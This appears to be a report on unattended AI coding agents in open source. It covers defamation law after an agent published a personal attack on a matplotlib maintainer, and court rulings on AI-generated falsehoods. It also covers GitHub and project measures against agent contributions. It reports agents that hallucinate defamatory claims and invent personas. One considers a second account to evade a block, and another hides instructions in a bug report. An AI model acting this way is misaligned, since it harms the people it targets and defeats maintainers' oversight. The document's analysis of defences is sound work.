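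A claim over Rathbun's article would struggle most with the requirement of a false statement of fact. A true statement does not qualify, and neither does a pure opinion, because nobody can prove it false. But calling something an opinion does not always protect the writer. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact. The article's statements might fare as follows:

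| Statement | Fact or opinion? | Likely basis for a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request without finding a fault in the code | Fact, and true | No |
| The agent had carefully analysed the codebase | Fact, and contradicted by the agent's own blog | No, because it is about the agent |
| The agent's 36% beat Shambaugh's 25% | Fact, and misleading | Weak, because a bad comparison of timings hardly damages a reputation |
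| The closure was prejudice and gatekeeping | Mostly opinion about events that readers could look up | Weak |
| He was insecure and protecting "his little fiefdom" | Mostly opinion, as a guess about motive | Weak, unless it implies that the writer knew something more |
| An invented thought in quotation marks | Fact in form, but readers know that nobody can quote a thought | Uncertain |
| Other hallucinated details presented as fact | Fact | Possible, depending on how damaging each detail was |

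Most of the article was therefore unfair but legal in the US. If an agent invented a criminal conviction, its operator would risk a much stronger defamation claim.

Publication is easy to show, since Rathbun put the article on a public blog and linked to it on GitHub. Taking it down later would not undo that. It is less certain that an operator counts as the publisher of text that a program wrote and posted. Google assumed for its motion in the Starbuck case that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

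The fault that a claimant must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who never read the article could hardly have known it was false. For a private individual, negligence can be enough, as it is in Tennessee. A volunteer programmer would probably count as a private individual, though the defence might argue that he had joined a public debate about AI. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog often and answer critics without asking, and the operator read nothing before it was published. That would be hard to present as reasonable care.

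The operator's position gets worse once they know about the article. Adams notes that courts can infer actual malice from a refusal to retract a false statement. When the agent Rathbun told its operator about the negative reaction, the operator only advised it to be more professional.

The harm a plaintiff must prove varies by state. In Delaware, people suing over certain kinds of statement need not prove a specific financial loss. Tennessee requires evidence of harm, but humiliation or emotional distress can be enough. Shambaugh says that his public reply has protected his name "for now", which would reduce any claim for a damaged reputation.

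### US rulings on AI-generated defamation

No court appears to have ruled on defamation by an unattended agent. The closest US cases concern companies' own chatbots and search summaries.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025. According to Adams, the evidence did not show that a reasonable reader could have believed the chatbot's false statement. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this output would probably be false.

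On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams in Delaware refused Google's request to dismiss a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a claim that he was involved in the 2021 Capitol riot.

The ruling only lets Starbuck try to prove his case, because at this stage the judge had to give him the benefit of the doubt. She even let him rely on the AI's supposed admission that it had told 2.8 million users falsehoods about him. Unlike Walters, he says he had warned the company, in two letters that reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements. Claims Journal (2026) also lists an AI's arguments for Starbuck's execution among the results that could make Google liable, but these came from an earlier chatbot, and he is not suing over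 them.

Claims over false AI statements can be large. The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking over $100 million from Google, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, had falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and customers cancelled contracts. The case went back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

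Unlike these defendants, an agent's operator did not build the model, and one person running an agent at home is unlikely to have reached millions of users. Both differences could help the operator. Other differences could hurt, because the operator chose the agent's task and instructions, and the agent published to everyone instead of answering one user's question. Warnings helped OpenAI, but an operator whose agent published without any could not rely on them.

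### The contrast with Germany

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for what its AI wrote and ordered it to stop displaying AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that, under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages becomes liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

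The Munich judges decided that an overview is different because it combines sources into new statements, using algorithms that Google controls. Google is therefore responsible for these statements as its own, even though users could check the links. The judges did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. Vetrugno sees a trend, and notes that a Hamburg court ruled against a claim made up by a chatbot in September 2025. However, the Munich order is interim, and Google has said it will appeal.

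Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free speech protection. The judges accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but they gave the opinion in the overview less weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

That reasoning could make an absent operator's best defence count against them. Not having read the article makes actual malice harder to prove in the United States, but saying so in Munich would concede that the opinion was not really the operator's and so deserved less protection. German law can also treat a claim about someone's state of mind as a statement of fact if evidence could settle it, so judges there might examine the claim that Shambaugh felt threatened more closely. It is uncertain how far the ruling would extend to a hobbyist,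 because LG München I relied on Google's control over its algorithms, whereas an OpenClaw user controls the instructions but usually not the model.

### The absent operator's share of the blame

The argument for judging an absent operator less harshly is that intentions matter, and ordering an attack is worse than carelessly allowing one. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they wanted bug fixes, gave the agent a fairly tame persona file and did not ask for the result.

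The agent also defended its operator in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes. It wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but asked what an operator can do "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator could have stopped the program, withdrawn its access to GitHub or required approval for every post. They could also rewrite the agent's character by editing a text file.

The operator chose to leave the agent unsupervised, and repeated that choice every time they told it to reply without asking them. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog, wrote that AI can't assume responsibility any more than a typewriter can. He is right about responsibility, but an agent, unlike a typewriter, can write articles its owner never expected. Another commenter, BCS, compared agents with cars and guns, and said that intent and negligence matter with those tools too. One of Shambaugh's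 readers summed up the operator's defence as having pulled the trigger without looking. Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it, which seems fairer because it assumes carelessness but no wish to hurt anyone.

The operator's absence is a reasonable excuse for not predicting this article, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. But the operator left the agent running in the days that followed, knowing people were objecting, and absence is a poor excuse for that. Operators who take the same approach now have less of an excuse, because the matplotlib case is widely known.

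### Identifying agents and their owners

Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let people trace an agent's owner. When he called for these rules in a post, he did not yet explain how they would work. Labelling an agent and tracing its owner impose very different burdens.

Adding a label takes an honest operator little effort, and with one, 22 projects would have known that Kai Gritun was an AI agent. A label would not have stopped AISI's agent from inventing Lena Brandt, and a platform often could not tell who had left the label off. In the comments under Shambaugh's post about the operator, for example, one reader complained that AI agents were promoting their software. Curtis, who had recommended his own, replied that he was human and that the accusation was defamatory, but admitted that AI had written his comment. A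 platform that enforced labels would face many cases like this and would sometimes remove a human.

Traceable ownership would be more effective but have greater drawbacks. If GitHub had verified who owned Rathbun's account, a subpoena would have produced a reliable name. But an operator could avoid the check by registering the agent as an ordinary person, so closing this gap would require verifying everyone. That would be hard on contributors with good reasons to hide their names, such as people living under repressive governments or avoiding a stalker. They can now contribute with only an email address. A database of verified names would also attract thieves, and a company could use the courts to unmask a critic.

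A narrower rule could require proof of identity only for machine accounts and keep the owner's name private unless a court ordered its release. Human contributors would not have to prove their identity, but the rule would depend on operators registering their agents honestly, and an operator as careful to stay hidden as Rathbun's might not do so.

Shambaugh insisted only on proof that the person contacting him controlled the agent, not on a name. During a dispute, a maintainer mainly needs someone who reads messages and can stop the agent, and an operator can do both under a pseudonym. A maintainer who wants compensation would still need the operator's real name.

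## How maintainers and platforms limit unattended agents

A maintainer who cannot find an agent's operator can still control what reaches the project. During 2026, GitHub gave projects several ways to block or slow contributions from strangers, and some projects stopped accepting outside code. These measures would have kept out much of the unwanted code in the earlier cases, but they also keep out human contributors and do little about what an agent publishes elsewhere.

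### GitHub's settings

On 13 February 2026, a day after Shambaugh published his account of the matplotlib case, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can change the project's files. On 17 June, GitHub (2026) let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at a time. On 29 June, GitHub (2026) let projects restrict new issues as well. An organisation can now set the pull request cap once for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

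| Setting | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|
| No pull requests | Open issues, if the project allows them; nobody can see earlier pull requests |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Read all pull requests and comment on them |
| Cap on open pull requests | Open pull requests up to the cap, plus any number of drafts |
| Issues from collaborators only | Open pull requests, if the project still takes them |

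Either of the February settings would have blocked Rathbun's change to matplotlib and the malicious pull request to myNetwork. Either would also have kept OpenAI's model and every human entrant out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which takes entries as pull requests. Switching pull requests off also hides existing ones. If the myNetwork maintainer had done this during the dispute, Demir's warning would have disappeared from view along with the code. Old pull requests return when a project turns the feature back on, according to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*.

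None of these settings would have stopped the article about Shambaugh, because Rathbun published it on its own site, which GitHub hosted but matplotlib did not control. Wikipedia's block on Tom likewise ended the agent's edits but left its blog running. A closed queue might still have made Rathbun's article less personal. Shambaugh became its subject because he closed the pull request under his own name, whereas a setting blocks everyone automatically. But the agent could still have looked up who ran the project and chosen one of them to write about.

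The cap still allows pull requests but limits how many each user can have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT who says it has "helped us want to review pull requests again". It also quotes an endorsement from OpenClaw, whose developers had built their own bots to fight spam. GitHub chose both quotations, and neither includes figures. Projects can set the cap anywhere from 1 to 1,000, as Choinière (2026) notes in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a message to fellow developers of the mapping software GRASS. He left the list of exempt contributors empty so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

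The cap would have done little to limit Kai Gritun, an agent that opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. Even a cap of one per repository could have held back at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledges that a per-project limit doesn't stop someone who spreads pull requests across hundreds of projects, and it is exploring controls that would. Drafts also don't count toward the cap. Rathbun already turned old pull requests back into drafts as part of its routine, which would have made room for new ones without anyone reviewing or closing the old ones.

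### Asking someone to vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch a few days before the matplotlib case. Willison quotes its rule in *Vouch* (2026): "Unvouched users can't contribute to your projects." A trusted contributor vouches for a newcomer in a GitHub comment or with a typed command, and can also "denounce" someone, effectively blocking them. According to Vouch's introductory text, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, each project decides who qualifies and what the consequences are.

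Under this system, Rathbun would have needed someone at matplotlib to vouch for it, and anyone who checked its website first would have learned that it was an agent. The system would have been less likely to stop Kai Gritun, because maintainers who liked its code and thought it was a person might well have vouched for it. Jia Tan, the contributor who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, would certainly have found someone to vouch for the account.

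The risk grows when trust carries over from one project to the next. Projects can combine their lists to see whether someone else already trusts a contributor, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. In *Show HN*, a programmer called rosslazer presented an index he built that collects these lists from across GitHub and gives each user a score, with vouches from popular projects counting for more. He planned to add automatic approval next. An agent with a few vouches from well-known projects could then enter others without anyone there reviewing it, which is the danger Socket saw in Kai Gritun's record. A vouch from another project is a good reason to review a newcomer's work, but a poor substitute for that review.

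### Projects that take no outside code

In January 2026, tldraw, a company that makes a drawing tool with publicly readable source code, announced that it would close all outside pull requests automatically. In *Stay away from my trash!*, its founder, Ruiz (2026), writes that the code it had been receiving looked good and passed the tests, but the contributors almost always ignored the project's template and abandoned even large changes without signing the licence agreement. Some had dozens of pull requests open across dozens of projects. That resembles Kai Gritun's record, though Ruiz writes about people using AI tools and doesn't claim that any of the accounts ran unattended.

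Ruiz had caused part of the problem himself. He had a command that made Claude expand a hurried note into a complete issue, and when the note was too thin, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Outsiders' AI tools then produced fixes for it. His old one-line notes had never caused this trouble because they looked too careless for anyone to put effort into. Nobody who knew the project well enough to judge the issue had checked it before the tools wrote fixes. Rathbun also took an issue at face value, and matplotlib later dropped the proposal in it.

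Ruiz uses AI to write code and expects his team to do the same. He argues that when code is easy to write and bad work is hard to tell from good, a stranger's code is probably worth less than nothing to the project. People can still report bugs and request features, and tldraw's *Contributing* invites them to link to example code in their own copy.

Flue, a framework for building agents, has a less strict version of this rule. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, reports that the project closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it concerns a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. The maintainers decide there what they want changed, and their own agents write the code. Hashimoto expects large open-source projects to stop accepting outside contributions completely.

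Discarding the code would have removed most of the danger from the myNetwork pull request, because the maintainer would have received only a claim about a crash, with nothing to merge. But the text of an issue can also carry an attack, like the instructions that AISI's agent hid in a bug report. A project that passes every outside issue to its own agents exposes them to such instructions.

### Sorting the backlog with the project's own agents

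Vercel, a web hosting company, took this risk into account when it automated work on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes agents that each do one job, such as reproducing a bug, writing a fix or reviewing it. Each agent works in a sandbox that holds only the passwords and keys its task requires, and a further layer restricts its network access. The agents treat all outside content as potentially hostile, including links in comments.

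A person on the team has to approve every merge. In one case, a user asked on 24 July for a way to exclude chosen websites from the toolkit's web search. The first agent classified the request as a feature. Another wrote a small program to check that the feature was missing and then specified what to build. A third wrote the code and tested it by running a search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth rated the risks. Grammel then read the evidence and the code, and merged the change.

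After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests the project merged each week. Grammel and Dodds also write that the system "closes 70-80% of issues", which is its share of all closed issues, not of the backlog. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844, or 17%, and they give no later count for the 800 pull requests. Vercel sells the infrastructure the system runs on, so it has a reason to present the results well.

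Astro, a framework for building websites, reports a larger drop, from over 200 open issues to about 30. Phillips, in *How we built a software factory*, explains that separate agents reproduce a bug, find its cause, check that it is a bug, and fix it. The person who reported the problem then tries the fix in their own project, and a pull request opens only if they confirm it works. This would filter out many issues that nobody has. It would be less effective against an agent like AISI's, which could have had Lena Brandt confirm the fix.

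According to Grammel, whom Latent Space quotes, a team comes to trust a particular agent with particular instructions after seeing it fix one kind of bug many times. Maintainers have no such history with a stranger's agent. A project's own agents could also rerun the timings that come with performance fixes. When Qi and colleagues repeated such timings, most did not hold up. A project's agents could not have settled the matplotlib dispute, which was about whom the task was for.

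### Rules written for agents

Shambaugh tried persuasion in his reply to Rathbun, which he meant mostly for future agents. He advised them to read a project's contributing guide, or at least the comments under the issue, to learn how the project works before starting on anything. But an agent looking for work in another project has no reason to open an old matplotlib thread. Future models may pick up the advice in training, though an outsider could hardly tell whether it had changed their behaviour.

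Rathbun did read the reply and apologised, but it later still considered using a second account to get around a block.

Matplotlib has since made its rule much blunter. The June 2026 edition of its guide bars outside bots and agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting, and its pull request template asks contributors to disclose any use of AI. It is hard to know how well the rule works, because maintainers see only the agents that missed or ignored it. The ignored templates at tldraw are weak evidence for a similar reason, since Ruiz would have had less reason to suspect someone who filled in the template properly.

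Better evidence comes from agents whose operators were watching. Astro's agent kept changing the same line to fix one bug, which caused other bugs. Phillips reports that the agent stopped after the team added a comment explaining the line. OpenAI's model followed the speedrun's rule instead of its operator's. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 heeded warnings mainly when they came early.

Written instructions can therefore steer an agent, especially if it reads them before it starts. So short rules in files that coding agents load when they begin work on a project are a better choice than explanations in a thread after the refusal. It also helps if the rule fits the agent's task. Astro's comment helped the agent finish its job, and the speedrun's rule described how the model should submit its work, whereas an agent has to abandon its task to follow matplotlib's rule.

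### What open doors are worth

In November 2026, de Icaza said he was grateful for the AI-assisted pull requests he receives, but as a contributor he worries about strict rules. He had recently offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team already used in its own product. He disclosed that he had worked with AI, and the project rejected the fix under its guidelines. He argues that such rules punish honesty and leave useful fixes in private copies.

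The earlier cases support the first half of de Icaza's argument. Matplotlib turned away Rathbun, whose website said it was an agent, while 22 projects accepted code from Kai Gritun, whose profile didn't disclose this. But de Icaza would instead require contributors to understand the problem, test the fix and be able to discuss it "as a human being". An unattended agent doesn't meet these requirements, so his article defends people who use AI but gives little support to operators who leave their agents unattended.

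De Icaza and Ruiz both rely on AI tools, but de Icaza welcomes strangers' code and Ruiz refuses it. Ruiz's policy still keeps part of what de Icaza values in a pull request, because an issue at tldraw can also show that a user has a real problem. Under that policy, de Icaza would lose the accompanying code, which he sometimes repairs and merges himself when the author disappears. A company with its own agents can easily do without that code, but a volunteer with little time may not be able to.

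Limits on pull requests affect newcomers more than established contributors. In the discussion *New release*, one person replying to GitHub's February announcement called the settings "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and asked GitHub to detect agents' pull requests instead. Detection would spare beginners, but an agent can easily pass for one, as Kai Gritun did. The note-taking program Joplin now closes newcomers' pull requests without review. In its thread *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone with a year of contributions asked whether they still counted as an insider.

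The damage may take years to appear. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes how a stranger named Neil James reported a bug in Balter's WordPress plugin in 2017 and has since made more than a thousand contributions. James kept the plugin going when Balter had almost stopped, with seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026, agents made 478 of the plugin's 756 commits, and Balter read every change. Agents can now do much of the work that once needed a volunteer like James, but only if Balter is there to direct them. They could not have kept the plugin going in his absence, as James did.

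James began with a bug report, which tldraw and Flue would still accept, but he became a co-maintainer by writing major features. Fred Schott, who created both Astro and Flue, admits that narrowing a project leaves "this open hole" when its few maintainers go on holiday. A related fear is that automation would distance the team from its users, but Phillips says the team now talks to them more. Conversation may be enough to find the next maintainer, but these policies are less than a year old, so no one can know yet.

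Milder measures seem better for a project that depends on volunteers. The Carpentries rejects AI-generated solutions and comments on starter issues and leaves the rest of its queue open to people. Matplotlib asks newcomers to see their first pull request through to a decision before opening another, and a GitHub cap of one open pull request would enforce that with almost no burden on beginners. But the cap would still let each agent open one pull request, and Rathbun started the dispute with only one.
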